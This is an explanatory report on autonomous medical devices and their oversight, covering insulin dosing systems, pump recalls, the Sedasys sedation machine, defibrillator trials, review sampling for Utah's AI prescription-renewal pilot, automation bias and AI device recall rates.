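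For their main safety test, Russell and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, the share of time with glucose below 54 mg/dL. They decided in advance that the iLet would pass if it added less than one percentage point to that share. This was a loose standard, since participants typically spent about 3 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL at the start and the limit would have allowed about 17. The iLet passed by a wide margin, as the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.04 points, or about half a minute a day.

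The iLet was simple to use, but users could neither change a dose nor give themselves one through the pump. They made 64 unscheduled visits, compared with 12 in a comparison group half the size, and 9% stopped using the device before the trial ended. According to NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management*, their most common adverse event was high glucose caused by problems with pump equipment. The algorithm can increase the dose, but that doesn't help if the tube under the skin has bent or come out.

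### d-Nav adjusts doses between visits

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject insulin without a pump, and their doses may stay the same for months because nobody reviews them between appointments. Software for this problem often only gives advice. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* describes an FDA class for programs that recommend changes to insulin treatment, whose title specifies health care professionals as the users. d-Nav, from the Michigan company Hygieia, instead gives instructions directly to the patient. A clinician prescribes it and enters the starting regimen. The patient then measures glucose before injecting, and d-Nav displays the dose. It uses the stored readings to change the regimen over time, without a clinician approving each change.

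Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management in patients with type 2 diabetes*, compared care with and without d-Nav for six months in 181 people at three US centers. Both groups had regular contact with health professionals, so the group without d-Nav also received fairly attentive care. Average HbA1c fell from 8.7% to 7.7% with d-Nav and from 8.5% to 8.2% without it. Readings below 54 mg/dL were about equally frequent in the two groups.

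d-Nav has less immediate power than a pump because the patient has to inject the dose and can refuse. A pump can respond to a falling reading within five minutes, though, whereas an injection of long-acting insulin keeps working for a day or so. A patient with no training in dosing may also have little reason to doubt the number on the screen.

### Most recall injuries came from insulin that stopped

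Faults outside the dosing algorithm account for the largest injury counts in recent pump recalls:

| Device | Fault | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem Mobi pump (2026) | Detects a blockage that isn't there and stops insulin | 1,248 serious injuries |
| Phone app for Tandem's t:slim X2 pump (2024) | Crashes and restarts repeatedly, draining the pump's battery | 224 injuries |
| Medtronic 600 and 700 series pumps (2024) | A drop can damage electrical parts, so the battery dies early | 170 reports of glucose above 400 mg/dL and 11 of ketoacidosis |
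| Tandem Mobi pump, earlier recall | Wrongly detects a motor failure and stops insulin | 4 serious injuries |

The companies had received no reports of deaths from the first three faults. In the largest recall, insulin stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Repeated false alarms therefore do the most harm to people who sleep through them or have learned to ignore them.

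A minor accessory such as a phone app can disable an insulin pump. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, each restart of the app set off more Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery. In March 2024, Tandem told customers to install a corrected version. In August it warned them that batteries might still be draining and released another version. Dropping a Medtronic pump even once can also shorten its battery life, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*.

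Faults in parts that only warn the user have also stopped insulin delivery. The earlier Mobi recall, which MedTech Dive covered, involved the motor that makes the pump vibrate during an alarm, according to the FDA. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes faulty speaker wiring that can stop insulin delivery in the t:slim X2. There is some logic to shutting down a pump that can't sound an alarm, because such a pump is dangerous, but a shutdown also cuts off the patient's insulin. Continuing at the ordinary background rate might often be safer.

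These recalls show that withholding insulin is not always the safe choice. Withholding it for an hour or two is safer than giving too much, and the first pumps that could suspend insulin did so for at most two hours. But a patient whose pump stops for a whole night can wake up seriously ill.

The dosing software has had faults too. In 2025 Tandem found that a new version, Control-IQ+, could misjudge the trend in glucose after a gap in sensor data if the reading just before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. This could cause it to give too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). The special controls require companies to test what happens when a connection returns, but the released version still had this defect. A second defect could trigger an unexpected correction dose in pumps paired with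 one type of sensor, and RegDataLab (2025) lists 122,958 affected units.

Tandem told people affected by the first defect to turn Control-IQ+ off immediately and let the pump follow its fixed program. Manual control therefore let them stop using the algorithm quickly and keep their pumps. The iLet tested in the trial offered no manual dosing, so after a similar defect its users would have had to go back to injections or another pump.

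### Can the user stop announcing meals?

A fully closed loop would work without the user announcing meals or exercise. Meals are difficult because glucose starts rising well before insulin delivered under the skin takes full effect. If the software detects a meal only through the glucose sensor, the insulin comes late, and a large dose to catch up could cause low glucose afterward.

Medtronic's former diabetes business, MiniMed, has tested an algorithm called Vivera on 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. They spent three weeks announcing every meal, three announcing none and three announcing when they liked. Bellini reports these results:

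| Meals announced | Time in range | Time below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.3% | 0.2–0.3% |
| None | 73.8% | 0.2–0.3% |
| When the user chose | 76.7% | 0.2–0.3% |

Leaving out meal announcements reduced time in range by about two hours a day but didn't make dangerous lows more frequent. That is a good trade for someone who often forgets to announce meals. But the participants started with an average HbA1c of 6.9% and about 83% of their time in range, so they were already managing their diabetes unusually well. A pump that needs no announcements would probably most benefit people who struggle with current pumps, and nobody has yet reported how Vivera works for them.

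In October 2026 a group led by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D published standards for calling a system fully closed-loop. According to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, the standards don't favor any technology and use a narrower glucose range than usual, 70 to 140 mg/dL. Systems in the lowest class must keep patients in that range more than 50% of the time, those in the next class more than 70%, and those in the highest more than 90%. An additional grade requires 30 minutes of moderate exercise without any time below 54 mg/dL. The lowest class corresponds to roughly 70% of the time in the usual range, so Vivera's results without announcements would put it near the lowest class.

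Every class must also keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%. The FDA's rule has no numerical limit of this kind. However, a limit on an average can miss a serious event. One percent of a week is about 100 minutes, and a patient could spend all of it in a single low during the night. Trials would need to report severe lows separately and be much larger than Vivera's to measure them.

The standards also require representative participants and real improvements in distress and quality of life among people who start out doing badly, so a company can't qualify by testing its system only on highly motivated people who eat few carbohydrates. Systems based on neural networks, which learn dosing patterns from data, are already in phase 3 trials, though Isaacs notes it's unclear how quickly they adapt when a patient's activity changes from day to day.

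Even with such a system, clinicians will have to teach people to recognize when the infusion site has failed. The sensor will show glucose rising and the software will order more insulin, but someone has to notice that none of it is reaching the body.

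## What happened when limits were too tight or too loose?

Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during bowel examinations, had such tight limits that few hospitals wanted it, and its maker withdrew it in 2016. The limits on implanted defibrillators were too loose. For decades doctors set the devices to treat fast heartbeats within seconds, but a trial published in 2012 found that patients did better when the devices waited longer or treated only the fastest rhythms.

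### A sedation machine that could only lower the dose

Propofol is a sedative that works and wears off quickly, so it suits a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel. But a little too much can stop a patient's breathing, and the US label reserves the drug for people trained in general anesthesia. When no one with that training is present, a nurse usually gives midazolam and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, and the patient stays groggy for longer. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, built Sedasys so that the same nurse and doctor could use propofol.

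According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the clinician chose the infusion rate, up to a starting maximum of 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the machine calculated an initial dose and gave it over three minutes. A recorded voice and a vibrating handset regularly prompted the patient to squeeze. If the patient responded slowly or not at all, the machine limited further increases. The clinician also had to wait three minutes between increases.

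| What the machine detected | What it did by itself |
|---|---|
| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised the flow of oxygen from 2 to 8 liters a minute |
| Blood oxygen down to 92%, or slowing breathing | Paused propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the patient recovered |
| Blood oxygen of 88% or less | Raised the flow of oxygen to 12 liters a minute |
| A serious alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing | Stopped propofol until a clinician restarted it |
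| Abnormal blood pressure or heart rate | Sounded an alarm and left the decision to the clinician |

The last rule reflects the machine's limited ability to identify causes. Low blood pressure can come from a fainting reflex, and in that case reducing the sedative may not be the right response.

Sedasys was therefore autonomous in one direction only, like the early insulin pumps that could stop insulin but not give more. Its limits also had a gap. A clinician could press a button for an extra dose, and according to the FDA, the machine gave a warning but didn't block the dose even if the patient had stopped breathing. In the main trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) conflicts with the FDA's account, describing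 the machine as blocking extra doses when breathing or responsiveness fell.

### The 1,000-patient trial

In 2007, eight US centers randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual midazolam and opioid. No anesthesiologist had to be present. The main measure combined how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%, so 20 seconds at 85% would score 100.

| | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
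|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Colonoscopy patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% |
| Colonoscopy patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

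The colonoscopy result was statistically strong (P = 0.004), and it held when the FDA left out two centers with unusually high scores. The difference in upper endoscopy, where the camera goes down the throat, could easily be due to chance (P = 0.315).

However, Sedasys patients stopped breathing about as often as the others. Both groups received oxygen, but only Sedasys automatically increased the flow when a patient's oxygen level fell, which probably explains part of its advantage. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for using the whole system than for the claim that the machine's control of the dose made patients safer.

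An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for conditional approval in 2009, but the agency refused in February 2010. It was worried about the 12 patients who became too deeply sedated, some of whom didn't respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. With numbers this small, the difference between 12 and 5 could be chance. But a deeply sedated patient may need help breathing, and the company hadn't tested whether its training prepared nurses and gastroenterologists to provide that help. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had also objected that the device couldn't prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

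The FDA also asked for data from a comparison group sedated by anesthesiologists. Johnson & Johnson replied that nobody had raised this before the refusal, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* (Becker's ASC). The company appealed, but the FDA canceled the December 2011 hearing and the two sides kept negotiating.

### The condition attached to approval

The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for sedation during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy in adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. One trained team member had to look after the sedation and do nothing else. An anesthesia professional also had to be immediately available on site, and the FDA expected the company to write this into its contract with each hospital.

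The agency specified how the company could get the staffing condition removed, which is more than Utah did in its original contract with Doctronic. It called for two studies. In one, of 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond properly to an alarm would keep the condition in place. The other would enroll 7,430 patients, about 30 times as many as Doctronic's original first stage. It would fail if anesthesia professionals had to rescue two patients, or even one if poor training was to blame. Passing would show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 needed such a rescue.

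This was a demanding test. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, Sedasys would have had about an 11% chance of passing. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about 83%, assuming the training was sound.

Caution was reasonable in 2013, because the absence of serious harm among the trial's 496 Sedasys patients ruled out only rates above about 0.6%. But the evidence that could justify loosening the limit had to come from hospitals willing to buy the machine while the limit applied. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both post-approval studies as terminated.

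### Why did Johnson & Johnson withdraw it?

Weak sales are the best-documented reason Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. In *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013), the company estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures, but by May 2015 only four US hospitals were using the machine. The company told Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, that it wanted to focus on faster-growing products. It was also cutting about 3,000 jobs in its device business. Neither fact explains why so few hospitals bought the machine.

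The price per patient looks like a poor explanation, since Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per use while an anesthesiologist's fees could reach $2,000, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). But the hospital wouldn't necessarily keep the savings. If an insurer pays separately for anesthesia, the insurer saves money and whoever provided the anesthesia loses income. Lin and colleagues, several of whom had been consultants for Sedasys, write that US practices had significant financial incentives to keep using anesthesia professionals, and that the company "presumably" saw no route to profit. For a hospital that used midazolam, the machine would have been a new expense, although faster recovery saved Lin's hospital in Seattle more than $14,000 a month in overtime.

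The staffing condition probably made this worse, although the company didn't blame it in its statement and Lin and colleagues didn't in their analysis. A clinic with no anesthesia professional on site couldn't use Sedasys, and a hospital that had one still had to keep that person available. A large hospital could share one professional among several rooms, as the Seattle hospital did with someone elsewhere in the building, so the condition didn't remove all the savings.

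*Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists other limits instead: the machine could only reduce the dose, it covered too few procedures, and most hospitals gained nothing financially. It draws on published articles rather than the company's records, so its diagnosis is reasonable but not proven.

Before Sedasys launched, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that these procedures often require deep sedation, which Sedasys wasn't allowed to provide. That was rarely a problem in Seattle. Of 2,677 colonoscopy patients there, 4 became markedly agitated or uncomfortable from too little sedation, and doctors completed 98.8% of the procedures, about the same as before. Upper endoscopy went less smoothly. *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Is Effective,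 Efficient, and Safe* reports marked agitation in 15 of 926 patients. The average procedure took under seven minutes, so a three-minute initial dose and a three-minute wait before an increase could take up most of that time.

The cautious alarms also made more work for staff. At a hospital in Toledo, Ohio, a reporter watched nurses repeatedly tell a drowsy patient to breathe deeply so that the machine would keep giving the drug, even though the reporter thought the patient's readings were fine. Each interruption like this may be defensible, but together they may make people give up on a device, as with the MiniMed 670G's exits to manual control.

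Sedasys faced well-documented opposition from anesthesiologists, who lobbied against it for years and, once approval looked likely, pressed for restrictive guidelines. They had income to protect, but the trial also raised a real safety concern. The effect of their opposition on sales is not well documented.

After Sedasys was withdrawn, nurses at the Seattle hospital continued to give propofol, using ordinary programmable pumps and following the same dosing and safety rules. They had treated more than 200 patients this way when Lin and colleagues wrote, which is too few to establish safety. But the hospital's experience suggests that much of the machine's value lay in the permission to let nurses give propofol, which the FDA had granted only with an anesthesia professional standing by.

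### External defibrillators and the bystander's button

Requiring a person to act doesn't always remove the benefit of delegating a decision to software. Automated external defibrillators, the boxes on the walls of airports and gyms, are useful even though they usually need someone to press a button.

The device reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest. A shock can stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump no blood. It can also stop some very fast rhythms that start in those chambers. A shock doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity, and it can push a normally beating heart into fibrillation.

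The American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals for automated defibrillators were stricter about needless shocks than about missed cases. The software should correctly withhold a shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that don't need one. For most fibrillation, the goal was to detect more than 90% of cases. A defibrillator checks the rhythm again after a couple of minutes of chest compressions, so it may still detect a case it missed the first time. Screening software usually has the opposite priority, because a false alarm leads only to another examination.

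The instructions for automated external defibrillators restrict their use to people who are unresponsive and not breathing normally, which prevents many needless shocks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 such people need a shock, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would advise 180 correct shocks and 8 needless ones. If people used the device on anyone who felt faint, and only 10 in 1,000 needed a shock, it would advise 9 correct shocks and about 10 needless ones.

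In most models, the software then tells the bystander to stand clear and press the button. The bystander needs no medical knowledge and can't order a shock that the software hasn't advised. Their job is to make sure nobody is touching the patient. This takes a few seconds and requires no extra person, since someone already had to attach the pads. Sedasys, by contrast, required a standby from the profession whose time it was supposed to save.

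### Implanted defibrillators that acted too soon

An implanted defibrillator has to work without a bystander, and its patient may be awake. Doctors program a heart rate and a delay, and the device acts when the heart beats faster than that rate for that long. It often tries a short burst of rapid pacing first, which can stop a fast rhythm painlessly, and gives a shock if that fails.

Doctors used to set implantable defibrillators to treat at low heart rates and after short delays because they believed that only fast treatment would prevent collapse and sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. But these settings could also trigger treatment for fast rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers, which are usually much less dangerous. In one earlier trial, MADIT II, such rhythms caused more than 80% of inappropriate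 shocks, and patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. The shocks may have weakened their hearts, but patients with weaker hearts may also have been more likely to get shocked.

MADIT-RIT could separate those explanations better because it assigned the settings at random. It enrolled 1,500 patients who had a high risk of dangerous rhythms but hadn't yet had one, and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

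| | Conventional | High rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at 170–199 beats a minute | After 2.5 seconds | None | After 60 seconds |
| Treatment at 200–249 | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 12 seconds |
| Treatment at 250 or more | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 2.5 seconds |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Patients treated inappropriately | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients treated for a ventricular rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
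| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Compared with conventional settings, the high-rate settings reduced the rate of first inappropriate treatment (pacing or shocks) by 79% and the death rate by 55% (hazard ratios of 0.21 and 0.45 in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*).

The evidence on deaths is less precise than the evidence on treatment. In the high-rate group, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from 15% to 76%. In the delayed group, the fall in deaths could be due to chance, but the trial gives no sign that longer delays increased deaths.

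The drop in treatment for ventricular rhythms, from 22% to 6% in the delayed group, is just as important. Doctors would have called those treatments appropriate because the device had identified the rhythm correctly. But most of these rhythms apparently stopped on their own if the device waited. The delayed settings still treated the fastest rhythms within 2.5 seconds, because waiting is most dangerous for those rhythms.

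Another randomized trial, ADVANCE III, supports waiting. In one group, devices began treatment when 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were fast. In the other, they waited for 30 of the last 40, which adds less than four seconds at 200 beats a minute. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting.

*Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* records that, after MADIT-RIT, doctors were advised to set devices to treat rhythms above 200 to 250 beats a minute and, from 170, either to wait 60 seconds before treating or only to monitor. In 2015, heart-rhythm societies from several regions jointly recommended that devices in patients like those in the trial start treating only at 185 to 200 beats a minute, and only after at least 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats. Devices already in patients keep their old settings until a clinician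 reprograms them.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that, with modern settings, about 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years, and proposes asking the patient for confirmation through a phone app. Any such system would still have to treat patients who don't answer, because someone in ventricular fibrillation can't respond.

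### What evidence would have shown the mistakes sooner?

When defibrillators treated patients early, unnecessary treatments were hard to detect, because if a device stops a fast rhythm after two seconds, nobody can tell whether the rhythm would have ended by itself after ten. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* points out that people often count each successful treatment as a death prevented, when it proves only that the treatment stopped the rhythm. Counting this way would make a device that treated too many patients look especially valuable.

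To find out whether devices could safely wait longer before giving a shock, doctors needed data from patients whose devices did so. The PREPARE study, published in 2008, tested more lenient settings in 700 patients and compared the results with those of patients in earlier trials. In the first year, 9% received shocks, compared with 17% under the older settings, with no increase in fainting from abnormal rhythms. Comparisons with earlier patients are weaker evidence than randomized ones, but a study like this could have justified a randomized trial much sooner. A registry described in *The Defibrillation Conundrum* included more than 500 patients with even more lenient settings, under which devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. The researchers attributed no deaths to the settings.

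The most useful trial missing for Sedasys was one that compared it with propofol given by an anesthesia professional, which it would have replaced at many hospitals. Such a trial could have measured staff time and costs under the staffing condition and shown before launch whether a hospital had any reason to buy the machine.

Separate evidence for each procedure would have helped too. In Seattle, 2 of 2,677 colonoscopy patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe, compared with 6 of 926 upper endoscopy patients, a rate almost nine times as high. The doctor called an anesthesiologist for one of the colonoscopy patients, but the anesthesiologist didn't have to do anything. A panel member had suggested in 2009 that the FDA exclude upper endoscopy, but nobody seconded the motion. The larger study then had a single limit on rescues for all patients, so too many rescues in upper endoscopy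 could have kept the staffing condition in place for colonoscopy.

Neither of the required studies would have measured any harm the limit caused to patients who never got Sedasys. In the 2007 trial, about 10 more patients in every 100 had low oxygen during a colonoscopy with the usual drugs than with Sedasys. Most such episodes are brief and harmless, but a safety study that included only Sedasys patients would miss all the episodes in patients given the usual drugs.

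## How are faults found once the software is in use, and what stops it?

While a clinician approves every case, that person can catch the software's mistakes before they affect a patient. Once that check ends, somebody has to find the mistakes among decisions that have already taken effect. Each of the usual methods misses something:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a sample of decisions | Decisions the reviewer would have made differently | Rare faults, and anything missing from the file |
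| Counting escalations and overrides | Sudden changes in how the software behaves | Wrong decisions that nobody questioned |
| Complaints | Problems that patients notice | Harm without symptoms, or harm that patients blame on their illness |
| Adverse event reports | Serious harm that somebody connects with the software | Serious harm that nobody connects with it |
| Outcome data | Harm that appears in hospital, cancer or death records | Recent faults, and often the cause of the harm |
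| Outside audit | Errors in the company's figures and weak points in its safeguards | Faults that leave no trace in the records the auditor sees |

Utah uses several of these methods at once. Under its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its software accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. The report also includes complaints, trends the company's doctors have noticed, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The office says in its FAQ that it verifies the key figures and has a legal duty to audit companies while their agreements are in force.

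### Reviewing one decision in ten

In the last stage of Doctronic's agreement, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose that 1 decision in 200 is faulty and the doctors review a random 10%. On average, the software will make 2,000 decisions before a faulty one enters the sample, and about 10 patients will have received a faulty decision by then.

If 0.5% of the software's decisions are faulty and doctors review a random 10% of all decisions, the software makes an average of 2,000 decisions before a faulty one is reviewed. For a 95% chance that the doctors review at least one faulty decision, the software has to make about 6,000, since 0.9995 to the power of 6,000 is about 5%. About 30 of those decisions would be faulty. If the doctors reviewed 5% instead, the figures of 2,000 and 6,000 would double to 4,000 and 12,000. A service renewing 500 prescriptions a month would take a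 year to reach 6,000, which is the entire first term of a Utah agreement.

Finding one faulty case is also weak evidence of how common such cases are. If an update doubled the fault rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, a monthly sample of 100 cases would contain one faulty case on average, up from 0.5. Nobody could distinguish that increase from chance within a few months.

Doctors can find faults sooner by reviewing the riskiest cases first. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions, 50 of them faulty, and doctors have time to review 1,000. Suppose the company can also pick out the 1,000 riskiest decisions, such as renewals of clot-preventing drugs or those for patients who haven't seen a doctor for a long time, and these contain 30 of the 50 faults.

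| Which 1,000 cases doctors review | Decisions before the first faulty case, on average | Decisions for a 95% chance of one | High-risk faults reviewed, of 30 | Other faults reviewed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 | 2 |
| The riskiest 10% | 330 | 1,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Half from the riskiest, half from the rest | 620 | 1,900 | 15 | 1 |

Reviewing only the riskiest cases finds the first fault six times as fast, but it can never find a fault in the other 9,000 decisions. It also depends on the company knowing where the risk is. If the software started misreading the labels of allergy tablets, reviewers who checked only clot-preventing drugs would never notice. Choosing half the reviews from the riskiest cases and half at random is slower, but it can find problems that nobody predicted, and the random half gives an unbiased estimate of the overall fault rate.

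Doctronic's contract describes its sampling as "structured" but doesn't specify how the company will choose the cases. The contract also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, which the software has already passed to a doctor, so the analysis will mostly find cases where the software was too cautious. It leaves out the renewals the software approved, where the more dangerous mistakes are.

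The company also plans to have a language model check every patient interaction, which would avoid the sampling problem. The contract gives no figure for how many faults this second program catches. It would work from the same conversation as the first, so it couldn't detect a failing kidney that the patient never mentioned, and two language models may make similar mistakes. The second program may be most useful for choosing which cases a doctor should read.

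### Do the reviewers notice the faults?

The calculations above assume that a doctor recognizes every faulty decision in the sample. Experiments suggest that many doctors wouldn't.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on made no significant difference, even when those parts had nothing to do with the disease.

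Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors given AI advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The gap probably overstates the harm from following bad advice, because part of it comes from lacking good advice in those three cases.

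Experience helps radiologists catch software's errors, but even the most experienced miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

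Wrong advice was common in these experiments, but if 1 renewal in 200 had a fault, a doctor checking a sample of 100 a month would see a faulty case only about once every two months. People are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* by slipping mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. Radiologists missed only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where half of the mammograms showed cancer.

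If reviewing doctors also missed 30% of faulty renewals, the average wait for the first detected fault would rise from 2,000 decisions to about 2,900, and the number needed for a 95% chance of detecting one would rise from 6,000 to about 8,600. Renewals differ from mammograms, so the real miss rate could be higher or lower. A company could estimate it by planting faulty renewals among those its doctors review. If the doctors caught 14 of 20, the fault rate found in its reviews would probably be too low by roughly a third.

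Another precaution is to hide the software's decision until the doctor has made one. This takes longer, because the doctor has to work through the case instead of approving an answer. But it removes the suggestion that misled clinicians in all three experiments on wrong advice, and the extra time is more manageable for a service that reviews only 10% of its cases.

Reviewers may also lose skill as software takes over the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterward. The study compared two periods and didn't assign anyone at random, so the drop may have had another cause. If the effect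 is real, it would be a particular problem for staged release, in which doctors make fewer decisions over time but still have to judge whether the software got them right.

### Overrides, complaints and injury reports

Counting how often people override the software takes little work and covers every case. In its second stage, Doctronic must track how often patients ask for a doctor and how often pharmacists send a renewal back. If pharmacists normally return 10 renewals in 1,000 but return 30 in 1,000 in the week after an update, the company has good reason to investigate that day, long before a random sample would reveal a problem.

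A low count of returned renewals is harder to interpret. Pharmacists may return few because the renewals are sound, or because the pharmacy is busy. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose or a drug interaction, but usually can't see the patient's kidney tests.

Complaints depend on patients noticing a problem and knowing whom to tell. Utah has three places to complain: the AI office for general concerns, the Division of Professional Licensing for a practitioner's conduct, and the Division of Consumer Protection for deceptive business practices. A patient who got the wrong renewal might reasonably choose any of them. Unless the three share complaints, each could receive a few about the same fault and not recognize a pattern.

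Some harm produces no complaint. In its April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that patients who keep refilling drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". A patient whose blood pressure tablets work moderately well has no reason to complain, even if a doctor would have switched them to something better.

The FDA keeps a national database of adverse event reports for medical devices. Manufacturers must generally report within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Patients and doctors in private practice can report but don't have to. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so 10 reports could come from a thousand uses or ten million, and nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

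The reports often contain too little information to show whether AI contributed to the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 25% of them, but another 35% didn't contain enough information to tell. Missed diagnoses are especially unlikely to reach the database. If software judges a mole harmless and another hospital finds a melanoma two years later, the doctor who finds it may not know that software was involved.

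Outcome data can reveal such cases, for example when discharged patients are matched against a cancer registry, but only after a delay. Outside auditors can work faster. According to the office's FAQ, independent firms and academic organizations review the decision logs of the acne and physical therapy pilots, with patients' identities removed. This should expose a company that miscounts its disagreements. But the logs contain only what the software recorded, and auditors can't look up what happened to patients without knowing who they are.

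Utah now also expects companies to publish results every quarter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says the public reports should give the pilot's current phase, the dates and benchmark results for each advance to a new phase, and a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the software. They should also compare how often reviewers disagree with the software to a measured rate of disagreement among humans. Outsiders would need these figures to judge Doctronic's 91% agreement rate.

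### How often do companies recall AI devices?

The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Most of these only assist a clinician, so their recalls are an imperfect guide to autonomous software, but no comparable figures exist for autonomous devices alone. In the United States, a recall may also be a correction, such as a software patch, that lets customers keep using the device.

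Two studies have counted recalls of AI-enabled medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database in November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed a similar group of devices until August 2024.

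| | Lee and colleagues | Ren, Fraser and Caiani |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| How soon | 43% of recalls came within 12 months of clearance | Half of recalled devices had been recalled by 458 days |
| Recall risk when clinical evidence was missing | Odds 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6–4.7) | Rate 1.39 times as high (95% interval 0.84–3.52) |

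Both studies suggest that many faults appear early. Lee and colleagues note that the share of recalls in the first year was about double that reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require companies to test a device on patients beforehand. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason, accounting for 109 of the 182 recalls.

But those 182 recalls involved only 60 devices, because Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall and a device separately, so a few devices with many recalls could strongly affect the 43% figure. The study's figures for first recalls are steadier. About 3.4% of all the devices had their first recall within a year, and about 8% within five years.

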